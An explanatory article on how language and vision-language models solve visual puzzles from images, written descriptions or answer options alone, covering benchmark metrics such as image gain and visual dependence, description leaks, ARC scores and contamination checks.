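# Solving Visual Puzzles Without the Image: What Language Models Do With Descriptions, Questions and Answer Options

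## Three ways to give a model a picture puzzle

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The earliest models handled only text, but many now also accept pictures. Their developers test them on visual puzzles, which are questions about charts, photographs, medical scans, or grids of shapes like those in intelligence tests. Models often answer correctly when given a written description instead of the picture, and sometimes without either.

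This matters because people normally read a score on a picture test as evidence that the model sees, in the practical sense that it takes in and uses what the picture shows. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, lists results on illustrated exam questions and maths problems as "vision benchmarks" (a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions used to compare models). *Seeing without Looking* (Lan and Walter, 2026) describes this reading of the scores as an assumption that people often leave unstated. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers also use such scores to compare models with human experts, including doctors. If a model can earn most of the same marks with the pictures deleted, its score is much weaker evidence that it sees, which would matter to a hospital choosing a model to read X-rays.

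### How a picture reaches a language model

A text-only language model takes in text and produces text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a long list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Everything afterwards is arithmetic on that sequence of embeddings. The model can't take a photograph as input because its lookup table only has entries for tokens.

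A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder, so that it can take images and text together. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) built an unusually simple one in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. They attached the image encoder of a different model to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The encoder, itself a neural network, turns the picture into a series of lists of numbers, one for each small patch of the image. A much smaller network, the projector, converts each list into an image token, which has the same format as the language model's own tokens. The language model processes the image tokens (Z) "exactly as if they were token embeddings", followed by the tokens of the question (q), and works out its answer from the joined sequence [Z; q].

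Lee and colleagues trained only the projector, so the language model that answers questions about pictures has the same weights as when it handled only text. Most developers also train the encoder and the language model together on pictures and text.

This route uses no caption. Image tokens are numbers, not words, and they can carry details that nobody would bother to write down, such as the exact tilt of a line. They are fairly coarse, though. OpenAI's documentation gives patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so a square image 1,024 pixels wide comes to 1,024 patches (which the company bills as 1,229 tokens for its GPT-6 Astra model). Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes up 1,296 tokens, roughly as many as a page or two of text. Both companies also state that their models do not receive the image file's metadata, so a label stored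 in the file cannot give the answer away, although the typed question still can.

Some models have no separate encoder. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (Ogata and Nakashima, 2026) distinguishes the encoder design from two others. In one, the system turns the picture into codes from a fixed list and puts them in the same sequence as the words. In the other, the language model receives the patches almost raw and does the encoder's work in its early layers. Google's Gemma 4 family includes both designs that use continuous patches instead of codes. Four of its five sizes have an encoder, while the 12-billion-parameter version passes each patch through a single matrix multiplication and the language model does the remaining processing.

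In all of these designs, the picture becomes extra entries in a sequence. The model can still process the sequence and produce a reply without those entries. The reply may be a statement that the image is missing or a description of an image that nobody supplied.

### One puzzle under three conditions

Take a small matrix puzzle, invented for the purpose. A drawing shows nine boxes in three rows. The top row holds one, two and three white circles, and the middle row one, two and three grey squares. In the bottom row there is one black triangle, then two black triangles, then a box with only a question mark. Under the drawing, as typed text, comes the question "Which option completes the grid?" with five options:

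- A. two black triangles
- B. three grey triangles
- C. three black triangles
- D. four black triangles
- E. three black squares

The answer is C. The number of shapes goes up by one along each row, while shape and colour stay the same. Each wrong option differs from the right one in exactly one attribute, a common design also used by the puzzle generator in *TACIT Benchmark* (2026).

In the image condition, the model receives the drawing and the typed text, as the test's designers intended. In principle, everything in the drawing is available to it, including details that don't matter, such as line thickness or a triangle's exact position in its box. The model has to find the boxes, count the shapes, tell grey from white and decide which differences matter, as well as work out the rule.

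In the description condition, researchers remove the drawing and put text in its place:

> Row 1: one white circle; two white circles; three white circles. Row 2: one grey square; two grey squares; three grey squares. Row 3: one black triangle; two black triangles; missing.

The model now receives [d; q], where d stands for the tokens of the description. Because this input is all text, a text-only language model can take the test too. The description keeps number, colour, shape and the layout of the grid. It omits line thickness and exact position, which aren't needed to solve this puzzle.

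But whoever wrote the description had already counted the shapes and decided that number, colour and shape were worth mentioning. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *I-RAVEN-X* about the usual way of turning matrix puzzles into symbols, which assumes perfect perception and skips the step of filtering out irrelevant attributes. So a right answer in the description condition is evidence about a model's ability to work out the rule, but very little evidence about its ability to pick out the relevant details from an image.

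A description can also be wrong, particularly when another model wrote it. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, give the example of a computer-drawn scene in which a small yellow cube is partly hidden behind another object. The model that wrote the caption described the yellow thing as looking "cylindrical or rounded". Asked for its shape, a model with only the caption answers that it is a cylinder. With the picture, the answer is a cube. (A program that draws a puzzle can print out an accurate description from its own records, so this particular trouble mostly affects descriptions of images from elsewhere.)

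In the no-image condition, researchers remove the drawing and give the model only q, which consists of the question and the five options. The model has no rows in which to find a rule, so one might expect it to be right one time in five.

The model can do better by tallying the attributes of the options. Four of the five are black, four are triangles, and three contain three shapes. Only "three black triangles" has the most common value for all three attributes, and it is the right answer. When each wrong option differs from the right one in a single attribute, the right one's attributes tend to be in the majority, so tallying can work on other puzzles too.

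How much of a puzzle is left without its image depends on the test's layout. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, put the grid and its eight options into a single picture. Deleting that picture would also remove the options and make the tally impossible. Some researchers replace the real image with a blank white one or random noise. Fu and colleagues do both, and also run the test with no image at all. Both replacements are similar to the no-image condition, but the model still receives image tokens, which carry no information about the puzzle.

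### Replaceable and unnecessary

People confuse the claim that words can replace the picture with the claim that the picture was never needed, partly because they use "text-only" to describe the evidence for either one.

A small change to the puzzle makes the description matter. Suppose the options are three black triangles, two black triangles, three black squares and two black squares. Each number and each shape now appears twice, so tallying them no longer points to an answer. Without the picture or a description, a model should be right about one time in four, or perhaps a little more often if it has seen enough of these puzzles to expect the last box to hold the most shapes. With the description, the puzzle is as easy as before. The model now needs either the picture or the description, whereas it could solve the original puzzle without either.

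A score in the description condition therefore means little without the score in the no-image condition. If a model gets 70% with descriptions and 65% without them, the descriptions added five percentage points, however good the model's written reasoning looks.

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a picture's information a caption carries by having a language model answer questions that require visual information from the caption alone. This measurement makes sense only if the questions are hard to answer without either the picture or a caption. For some questions, neither replacing the picture with a description nor leaving it out will work. One example is asking which of two nearly parallel lines is steeper. A person could measure the angles and include them in the description, but that would already answer the question.

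The no-image test rests on the reasoning, given in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), that a model that was reading the image should fail when the image is withheld, while one that was exploiting the text should keep much of its accuracy. But a high no-image score shows only that the model could have reached those answers without the picture. It doesn't show whether the model did so when the picture was there. On the original puzzle, a model might work out the rule whenever it has the drawing and fall back on the tally only when it doesn't, answering C either way.

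### Chance level, image gain and visual dependence

Chance level is the accuracy expected from picking among the options at random. It is 20% with five options and 12.5% with eight, the usual number in matrix puzzles. When the number of options varies between questions, the chance level of the test is the average over its questions. For example, Lee and colleagues give 26.4% for the questions they used from MMMU, a widely used set of illustrated university-level questions, and 12.2% for MMMU-Pro, a harder version of it. When the model has to write its own answer, the chance level is usually close to zero.

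Two further quantities compare the image condition with the no-image condition:

- image gain = accuracy in the image condition − accuracy in the no-image condition
- visual dependence = image gain ÷ accuracy in the image condition

If each question on a test has five options, chance is 20%. Say a model scores 75% with the images and 45% without them. Its image gain is 75 − 45 = 30 percentage points, and its visual dependence is 30 ÷ 75 = 0.40. A weaker model scores 50% with the images and 20% without them. Its image gain is also 30 points, but its visual dependence is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.60. Without the images, the weaker model does no better than chance, while the stronger one scores 25 points above chance.

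Some papers use other names for these quantities. Asadi and colleagues report a "mirage score", which is accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them. That equals one minus visual dependence, so the stronger model in the example has a mirage score of 0.60. Lee and colleagues call the no-image run "blind" and report the vision score minus the blind score, which is image gain. Fu and colleagues also use the name "image gain", but they subtract the average of three runs (no image, a white image and a noise image). Their visual dependence uses only the no-image run and matches the definition above.

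Visual dependence has a ceiling below 1 on multiple-choice tests because some blind guesses are correct. On a five-option test whose text gives no clues to the answer, a model that scores 100% with the images would be expected to score 20% without them, for a visual dependence of 0.80. For a model that scores 75% with the images, the ceiling is 1 − 20/75, or about 0.73, so a visual dependence of 0.40 should be compared with 0.73 rather than 1. There are ways to correct for lucky guesses.

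Fu and colleagues describe visual dependence as the fraction of a model's correct answers that required the image. This is true only if adding the images never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The stronger model answers 450 questions correctly without the images and 750 with them. If all 450 stay correct when the images are added, then 300 of the 750 correct answers needed the image, and the fraction is 0.40. But if the images cause it to get 50 of those 450 wrong, only 400 answers are correct both ways, so 350 of the 750 needed the image. The true fraction is then about 0.47, although both accuracies, and therefore visual dependence, are unchanged. Visual dependence is negative if the model answers fewer questions correctly with the images than without them.

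## Solving a puzzle from a description of it

A model's score in the description condition depends heavily on how the puzzle is described. Researchers have used ordinary sentences, codes, grids of numbers and the program code that draws the picture, and these leave the model quite different amounts of work.

A second small matrix, also invented, will help in comparing them. Each of its nine boxes holds one arrow, except the last, which is empty. Some arrows have thick shafts and some thin. The four options are thin arrows pointing up, right, down and left. In plain prose, the grid is:

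> Row 1: thin arrow pointing up; thick arrow pointing right; thin arrow pointing down. Row 2: thick arrow pointing left; thick arrow pointing up; thin arrow pointing right. Row 3: thick arrow pointing down; thin arrow pointing left; missing.

The arrow turns 90 degrees clockwise from one box to the next along each row, so the missing arrow points up. Thickness doesn't affect the answer. Each direction appears twice among the eight arrows and once among the options, so counting directions doesn't help, and a random guess has a 25% chance of being correct.

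### Prose, codes, number grids and drawing code

As with the first matrix, prose keeps only what the writer thought worth mentioning, here direction, thickness and the layout of the grid. It leaves out the rest, such as the length of the arrows. It also sorts things into categories, so if the drawing used three thicknesses, "thick" and "thin" would hide that. Prose works for nearly any picture, including photographs, but it works badly for shapes that have no name. A blob with three uneven bumps takes a paragraph to describe, and two readers of that paragraph would probably draw different blobs.

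Symbolic codes go further in the same direction. The best-known matrix puzzles are Raven's Progressive Matrices, a family of intelligence tests. Webb, Holyoak and Lu, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), wrote puzzles with the rule structure of a Raven's test but with digits in place of shapes. GPT-3, a text-only language model, did at least as well on them as the people they tested, who also worked from the digits. If 0 stands for up, 1 for right, 2 for down and 3 for left, the arrow matrix becomes:

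```
0 1 2
3 0 1
2 3 ?
```

This keeps the layout and one attribute, and loses everything else, including the irrelevant thickness. The code also adds something the drawing lacked, because the digits 0 to 3 have a familiar order that happens to match the order of the quarter turns. A problem about rotation has become a problem about counting. If up were 2, right 0, down 3 and left 1, the rows would be 2 0 3, 1 2 0, and 3 1 followed by a gap. The information would be identical, but a rule along the rows would be much harder to spot. So success with a code shows that a model can find an abstract rule in that code, and a good choice of code can make the rule much easier to find.

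A number grid describes the picture square by square, with a number for each colour. On a grid of five by five, an arrow pointing up might be:

```
0 0 1 0 0
0 1 1 1 0
1 0 1 0 1
0 0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0 0
```

The grid keeps the colour and position of every square but loses any detail smaller than a square, so telling thick shafts from thin ones would take a finer grid. It also doesn't identify the arrows or indicate that they matter. The model has to recover the object from a single sequence of numbers, listed row by row. In a grid 30 squares wide, a square and the one directly below it are 30 numbers apart in that sequence, although a person looking at the picture sees them touching.

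Drawing code is the text from which a program produces the picture. SVG, a common format for web graphics, can specify the same arrow as a line and a triangle:

```
<line x1="50" y1="90" x2="50" y2="30" stroke="black" stroke-width="2"/>
<polygon points="50,10 40,30 60,30"/>
```

Drawing code keeps the geometry exactly but not the appearance, so the model has to work out from coordinates that, say, the triangle's tip is at the top or two shapes overlap. The code can even contain more than the picture does, since a shape completely hidden behind another still has its own line of code. It can also reveal the rule unintentionally. A programmer would probably draw the arrow once and reuse it with `rotate(0)`, `rotate(90)` and `rotate(180)`, which gives the solution to the first row. Drawing code exists only for pictures that somebody made with such a program, so it doesn't help with a photograph.

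### When the describer does the solver's work

Here is the arrow matrix again, in a wording that a helpful person might easily produce:

> In each row, the arrow rotates a quarter turn clockwise from one box to the next. In the third row it points down and then left. The last box is missing.

This description is accurate, but the describer has already done the hard part of the puzzle, which was finding the rule. The model only has to turn a left-pointing arrow by a quarter turn. It doesn't need the first two rows, which the description leaves out, and it doesn't have to rule out thickness. A model that could never find the rule could still answer correctly, and its explanation ("the arrow rotates clockwise, so the answer is up") would look just like that of a model that had found it.

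Most leaks are smaller. "The arrow now points right" leads the reader to treat the boxes as stages of one movement. "Rotated by 0, 90 and 180 degrees" presents directions as an arithmetic series, much as the digit code does. Leaving out a feature because it turned out not to matter is also a leak, and is hard to notice because nothing in the description looks wrong.

A fair description therefore has to include enough detail without giving away any of the solution, and these requirements need separate checks. To check for omissions, someone can draw the puzzle from the description alone and compare the drawing with the original. This won't reveal a leak, because a reader could still draw the puzzle correctly if the sentence about quarter turns were added to the neutral wording.

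To prevent leaks, each box needs a description that someone could have written without seeing any other box. One way to ensure this is to show the describer one box at a time, in random order, with a fixed list of features to report (shape, number, direction, thickness and so on) whether or not they vary. The describer should use the same word for the same thing each time and treat the options exactly like the boxes, since describing the correct option more carefully would itself be a textual cue. The control from the previous section, a run with the options but no grid, also applies here.

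Some puzzles cannot be described fairly. For example, the rule might be that the third drawing in a row is the first two laid on top of each other. A box-by-box description may be too vague to show this rule, but a description that mentions the overlap gives it away.

### Maxim Lott's worded IQ test

The journalist Maxim Lott ran the best-known early trial with prose descriptions in March 2024. Lott had already given several AI models matrix-type IQ tests as images, and all of them had failed. Some of GPT-4's answers applied sensible logic to a misread picture, so Lott described all 35 matrices of Mensa Norway's online test in words, aiming to be clear enough that a smart blind person could, in theory, draw each question accurately.

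GPT-4 had done too badly on the images to receive a score. When it was given descriptions instead, it averaged 13 correct answers out of 35 over two attempts, which Lott converted to an IQ of about 85, the lowest that the test reports. Each question has six options, so guessing would give about 12 correct answers out of 70 over two attempts. GPT-4 got 26, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

However, Lott compared the models with simulated random guessers, which a model can beat without using the grid, by tallying the attributes of the answer options. Lott's blind-person standard requires the descriptions to be complete, but it does not stop them from giving away part of the solution. The trial is good evidence that GPT-4 did better with descriptions than with images, but weaker evidence about how much of the reasoning was its own.

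Lott's website, Tracking AI, has since followed how models do on the Mensa test, with separate entries for versions that take the test as text and versions that take it as images. In June 2025, text versions held all of the top ten places, according to Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025). Voronoi's label for the leaders, "text-only models", describes how they took the test. OpenAI's o3, which came first, can also take images. By April 2026, a vision version of GPT 5.4 Pro shared first place, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026), so the best vision entry had caught up with the best text entry. These rankings compare different models, so they don't show how far apart one model's text and vision scores were, and the gap could still have been wide further down the list.

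### ARC, where the numbers came first

The ARC puzzles, which the researcher François Chollet devised, reverse the usual order. People see them as grids of coloured squares, but the grids are lists of integers and the colours are a convenience for human eyes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, from the nonprofit that runs the tests, gives a tiny example. The first pair of grids looks like this:

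```
input      output
1 0        1 1
0 0        1 1
```

In the second pair, the input has a single 4 and the output is all 4s. The third pair follows the same pattern with a 6. The test input has an 8 in the bottom right corner, so the solver has to produce a grid of four 8s. ARC Prize notes that the matching of colours to numbers is arbitrary.

Real tasks are much harder. According to ARC Prize's *ARC AGI 2*, grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 squares with ten possible symbols, the solver has to choose the height and width of the output as well as fill it in, and an answer counts only if every square is correct. There are no answer options to compare, and even a three by three output can be filled in a billion ways, so a model without the grids would have to guess, with practically no chance of being right. That makes ARC a cleaner demonstration than a multiple-choice matrix test. Nobody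 translated a picture into words either, so no describer could have leaked the rule.

Some ARC scores come from images, although the standard tests appear to use text. For the first two versions, ARC Prize's testing policy has the model receive the task and return an answer grid, without tools. The policy also admits models that can't take images and commits the organisation to the same procedure for everyone it tests. Because the tasks' native format is numeric, the models almost certainly work from the numbers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the model acts, sees what changes and has to discover the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) confirms that the standard test returns each frame of the game as text. However, ARC Prize describes two prize entries in its own competition that turn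 the frames into images and show them to Gemma-4-31B, a vision-language model, so their scores on the same games come from images.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists these figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, dated 17 November 2026:

| Version | What the model works from | What it has to produce | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Number grids: example pairs and a test input | The whole output grid | 98.5% |
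| ARC-AGI-2 | The same format, with harder tasks | The whole output grid | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Text frames from a game | One action after another | 100% |

The 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is based on how many actions the model needed compared with people, not just on the share of games it finished. Google's and Anthropic's best listed models equal GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-1 and are close behind on the other two versions. The ARC guide still records that models like GPT-4 scored below 5% when asked directly for the answer. Scores have risen greatly since then, while the puzzles have stayed in the same numerical form.

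Language models began to do well on ARC-AGI-3 very late, then improved very fast. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%. It may have struggled to make sense of a picture written as numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that a frame can measure 64 by 64 squares, which is 4,096 numbers, with 16 possible colours. The standard harness (the program that passes messages between game and model) also limited how much of the game the model could look back on. It discarded the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is room for only 42 full-sized frames even at one character per square. It also deleted the model's private reasoning after every move.

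OpenAI changed those two things, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar jump for the next model, whose best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that manages memory the way OpenAI does. GPT-6.2 also used the adapter when it scored 100%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. A better memory doesn't make numbers easier to read, so forgetting must have caused a good part of the earlier failure.

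The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3", makes the opposite claim. Both claims could be right, but about different models. The paper's system uses openly available weights and has to run offline on a single graphics processor, and a smaller model may well struggle to find objects in 4,096 numbers even though GPT-6 does not.

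In its notes, GPT-6 Astra turned the numbers into a description of objects and relations. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way the player faces. Others list the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to change them. The model received bare squares in ARC-AGI-3 and wrote this description itself, whereas in Lott's test a person wrote one from the picture before the model saw anything.

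### Imagining shapes from spoken letters

Matrix puzzles consist largely of things that are easy to name or count. Psychologists have long used another kind of task, in which people are supposed to find the answer by looking at a picture in their head. In one example, the solver imagines a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left, and attaches a capital J to the centre of the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. The instructions don't mention an umbrella or describe the shape of a D. The solver has to supply the shapes as well as put them together, so in that respect the instructions are the opposite of a leaking description.

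McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave 60 such items to people and language models. They wrote 48 of the items, with two to four steps each, and took the other 12 from a 1989 study by Finke, Pinker and Farah. The 100 human participants did 15 items each. They heard recorded instructions, so that printed letters would not influence the letters they imagined, and were not allowed to draw. The models received the instructions as text.

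Since a shape can reasonably look like more than one thing, the scoring relied on judgement. A further 376 people saw a drawing of each intended result and rated how well an answer matched it, from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Completely"). McCarty and Morales also rated every answer, and the final score was the average of the two sets of ratings. The human participants had a mean score of 2.85, which is not equivalent to 57% because the lowest possible rating is 1.

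Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65, GPT-5 3.35, o3-Pro 3.31 and o3 3.13. McCarty and Morales count all four as better than people, but this is doubtful for o3. Its p-value of 0.0067 is above the significance threshold of 0.0028 that they set to account for making 18 comparisons. The p-values for the other three are well below the threshold. Most of the remaining models did worse than people, often much worse.

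Written reasoning made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 2.04 at its minimal reasoning setting and improved at each higher setting, up to 3.35. But o3's score fell to 2.77 when it had to generate an image at each step and use it. This could mean that solving these items doesn't require pictures, but o3 may also have been working from bad drawings, because image generators are poor at combining parts as instructed.

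McCarty and Morales conclude that manipulating language may be enough for a task that most psychologists thought needed mental pictures. The models were given only text, but GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro can also take images, so their developers must have trained them on pictures, and they may have learned what a D looks like from pictures of Ds. None of the text-only models in the study, which included DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, reached the human average. That might be because they had never learned from pictures, or just because they were weaker models. The closest to a controlled comparison is between Qwen 3, which scored 1.58, and its vision-language sibling Qwen 3 VL, which scored 1.99, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that a model can do these tasks without being given a picture, but not whether it could do them if it had never learned from pictures.

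### Could the models have known the answers already?

Mensa Norway's test and many discussions of it are public, so a model's training data might have included the puzzles. Lott's wording was new in 2024, so a model could not have recalled the described question word for word. But a list of the correct letters in order, or a forum post explaining question 20, would still have helped.

Tracking AI therefore also gives the models a second, new set of questions that is not on the internet. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported that OpenAI's o1 performed well on both the established test and the new one. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that its successor, o3, scored higher on the public questions than on the offline ones. Contamination would produce that gap, but so would harder offline questions. Giving both sets to the same group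 of people would show whether the offline questions are harder. At worst the public score is too high, but it would be hard to explain the offline result as memory.

ARC has stronger protection. ARC Prize tests commercial models on "semi-private" tasks that it doesn't publish, and requires the companies to agree not to retain the data. It acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time, because the tasks pass through the companies' systems, so it treats a narrowing gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks as a possible sign of leakage.

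A company can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, and ARC itself publishes 1,000 training tasks for that purpose. Whether such practice spoils the result depends on what the result is used to claim. Heavy practice considerably weakens the claim that the model has a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but not the claim that it can solve the puzzle from text, because the model still has to find the rule of a new task in the numbers it receives. Recalling the answer to that particular task would be a problem, but private tasks make that unlikely.

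McCarty and Morales argue against memorisation on the imagery items, pointing out that 48 of the 60 were new and that no model solved all of the 12 older ones. The second argument is fairly weak, because partial memory would give partial success. The first is strong, particularly for odd inventions such as a computer mouse made from an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D. But it is weaker for later models, because the instructions and intended answers are now on GitHub, where developers can collect them as training data.

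## Whether failures lie in seeing or in reasoning

GPT-4 did better on Maxim Lott's matrix puzzles when they were described in prose than when they were shown as images. The obvious explanation is that it could reason better than it could see. Researchers now deliberately compare results on descriptions and images to find out why a model fails.

The argument starts with a model that answers a puzzle wrongly in the image condition. The same model then receives a faithful description, with the same question and options, and answers correctly. So it can work out the answer once it has the facts, and the fault must lie in extraction, which means getting the relevant content out of the picture. (Extraction can fail in more than one place. The image encoder may lose a detail, or the detail may survive in the image tokens without the language model making use of it. The comparison can't tell these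 apart.)

If the model also fails with the description, much less follows:

| With the image | With the description | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Extraction |
| Wrong | Wrong | Reasoning or the description, possibly with bad extraction as well |
| Right | Wrong | The description |
| Right | Right | None |

Guessing can put a puzzle in the wrong row. Suppose a model guesses at random on 100 four-option puzzles in both conditions. It will get about 75 wrong with the images, and about 19 of those 75 right with the descriptions. Those 19 would look like extraction failures, although the model was only guessing. Repeating the runs helps, as does comparing total scores instead of results on single puzzles.

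### Captions for nine benchmarks

In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu and colleagues tested eight openly available vision-language models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. They ran each question under five conditions: with its image, with a short caption instead, with no image, with a blank white image, and with random noise. InternVL3-14B wrote all the captions, so the eight models worked from the same text.

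One of their measures is the share of a model's accuracy that disappears when a caption replaces the image:

- caption substitution = (accuracy with the image − accuracy with the caption) ÷ accuracy with the image

The name is a little confusing, because a low value means the caption is a good substitute. A model that scores 80% with images and 60% with captions has a caption substitution of 0.25. Zero means captions work as well as images, and a negative value means they work better.

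The other measure applies to a single question:

- modality differential = (g_image − g_caption) ÷ (|g_image| + |g_caption|)

Here g_image is the model's score on the question with the image, minus its average score over the three runs without a useful picture, and g_caption is its score with the caption, minus the same average. If the model is right with the image, wrong with the caption, and right in one of those three runs, then g_image is 2/3, g_caption is −1/3, and the modality differential is (2/3 + 1/3) ÷ (2/3 + 1/3) = 1.

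The modality differential would also have been 1 if the model had been right in none or all of the empty runs, because the baseline cancels out when each answer is either right or wrong. The differential is then 1 if only the image leads to the right answer, −1 if only the caption does, and 0 if they do equally well (counting zero divided by zero as zero). Averaged over a benchmark, it is therefore accuracy with images minus accuracy with captions. A benchmark whose questions give away all the answers would score 0, and so would one that needs its pictures but has perfect captions.

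Models scored at least as well with captions as with images in about a third of the 72 model-benchmark pairings. InternVL3.5-30B, for example, scored 45.3% with images on the illustrated university questions of MMMU and about 57% with captions (calculated from its caption substitution of −26.2%). By the argument above, many of its errors were extraction failures, since it did better with another model's captions than with the images. But the eight models did almost as well on MMMU with no image, so a good caption score on that benchmark is weak evidence that the captions conveyed what the images showed.

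The half-hidden cube that the model called a cylinder because of a misleading caption came from CLEVR, one of the nine benchmarks. "Cylinder" was a sensible conclusion from the caption, though someone who looked only at the description condition might blame the model's reasoning.

Some of the other results can't be interpreted. With the images, the models averaged 5.5% on RealWorldQA and 7.2% on both WorldVQA and SPARKLE-TSP, a route-finding test. At that level, a change from 5% to 6%, or one question in a hundred, gives a caption substitution of −0.20. Averaged over all nine benchmarks, InternVL3.5-30B has a modality differential of +0.01, which slightly favours images, and a caption substitution of −0.31, which strongly favours captions. Benchmarks with very low accuracies probably explain much of that contradiction. A sample question from RealWorldQA asks which of three objects is smallest,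 and a guess would be right one time in three. An average of 5.5% therefore suggests a problem with the answer format or the marking, and is little evidence about either sight or reasoning.

### Separate tests of perception and reasoning

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, tried to diagnose failures puzzle by puzzle. Their benchmark has 1,000 abstract puzzles and 500 with photographs or other natural images. The puzzles include sequences, matrices, odd-one-out questions, rotated figures and three-dimensional shapes. Thirteen models without image tools averaged about 26% on the abstract puzzles, where guessing would give 25% and people scored 90%. OpenAI's o3, which could crop, enlarge and rotate the pictures, reached 50%. This suggests that examining the pictures more closely helps, although o3 may also reason better than the other models.

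For each puzzle that a model failed, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked it simple questions about the picture, such as how many red circles it shows. They also asked a reasoning question entirely in text, which supplied the facts the model should have seen. In the original version of February 2026, five models failed only on perception in about 56% of cases, on both in 43%, and only on reasoning in 1%. The researchers concluded that models reliably apply the right logic once they have perceived the picture correctly.

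The figures don't support that conclusion very well, because the reasoning question included the rule (for instance, that each element rotates clockwise by 45 degrees) as well as the facts. A correct answer shows that a model can apply a rule, but finding the rule is usually the harder part of such a puzzle.

In 43% of failures, the model got both kinds of question wrong. The paper attributes most of these to perception errors that carried over into the reasoning, but the reasoning question had no picture to misread. Taken at face value, models failed a much easier, text-only version of the puzzle in about 44% of cases.

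The 1% figure for pure reasoning failures is also less impressive than it looks, because a case counted only if the model answered every question about the picture correctly. The models got 74% of the counting questions and 58% of the position questions wrong, so very few cases could have qualified. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/55, which suggests 55 failures per model and only three pure reasoning failures in total.

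A revision from autumn 2026 adds a better test, in which the model first describes the puzzle and then solves it. For comparison, GPT-5.2 drafted reference descriptions that had to cover every panel and option without stating the rule or hinting at the answer. A person then checked each one against the picture for omissions and leaks. The strongest models still failed 9 to 12% of the puzzles they had described correctly. These failures are hard to attribute to errors in reading the image, because the model had already stated the right facts.

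However, the revised tests also shrink every image to at most 250,000 pixels (500 by 500 for a square image). Some of the extraction failures might disappear with larger images.

### Rebus puzzles stay hard in words

A rebus is a picture riddle that stands for a word or phrase. The word WATER, printed along a downward curve, means "waterfall". The solver has to write the answer, so guessing would almost never work. Lee, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Puzzled by Puzzles*, collected 432 of these and tested several models with the images. They then gave four of the models a detailed caption of each puzzle instead. Counting only exact matches as correct, the results were:

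| Model | With the image | With the caption | Caption substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 48.2% | 41.1% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 18.8% | 16.0% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.3% | 7.9% | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.0% | 3.2% | −0.07 |

Good captions didn't noticeably raise any of these models' scores; Qwen's increase amounts to one puzzle. Expert human solvers got 76%, so there was plenty of room for improvement. If the models had failed mainly because they couldn't make out the pictures, the captions should have helped a lot. This result fits the paper's explanation that the failures come more from reasoning than from perception.

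It also suggests that reasoning models such as o4-mini lose more accuracy without the image, because they can't go back to it while they reason. o4-mini did lose the most percentage points, but it also started with the highest accuracy. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost the same share of its accuracy.

The captions may be partly at fault, since a rebus is hard to describe neutrally. A rebus for "head over heels" might show the word "head" printed higher than the word "heels". Describing "head" as "over" "heels" gives away the answer, while describing it as "above" "heels" leaves the solver to think of "over".

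### Problems written in both forms

A cleaner comparison uses problems that researchers design from the start to present the same information as an image and as text. IsoBench did this in 2024, and *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* reports that models scored systematically higher on the text versions.

In the same year, Wang, Ming and colleagues built a similar benchmark, SpatialEval, from maps, mazes, grids of animals and photographs (*Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?*). They gave the models the text, the image or both. On the animal grids, the language model Mistral-7B scored 62.1% from text, while a vision-language model built on it scored 47.1% from images.

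Adding an image could even lower a model's score. LLaVA-1.6-34B, another vision-language model, scored 59.1% on animal grids with the text alone, but 39.0% when it also had the image. The text contained all the facts both times, so the image must have interfered with the model's use of the text.

Wang and colleagues suggest that such models in effect translate the picture into language and then reason in language, and that their translation is worse than a person's. This explanation fits the animal grids, whose text version lists each row in words, such as "elephant, cat, giraffe". To count the rabbits, a model only has to count a repeated word. It fits the maps and mazes less well, because many of the open models were close to chance there even with text. Each maze was written as a block of keyboard characters, with a # for each piece of wall. A model that fails on this text may be unable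 to plan a route or unable to recognize a maze in the characters.

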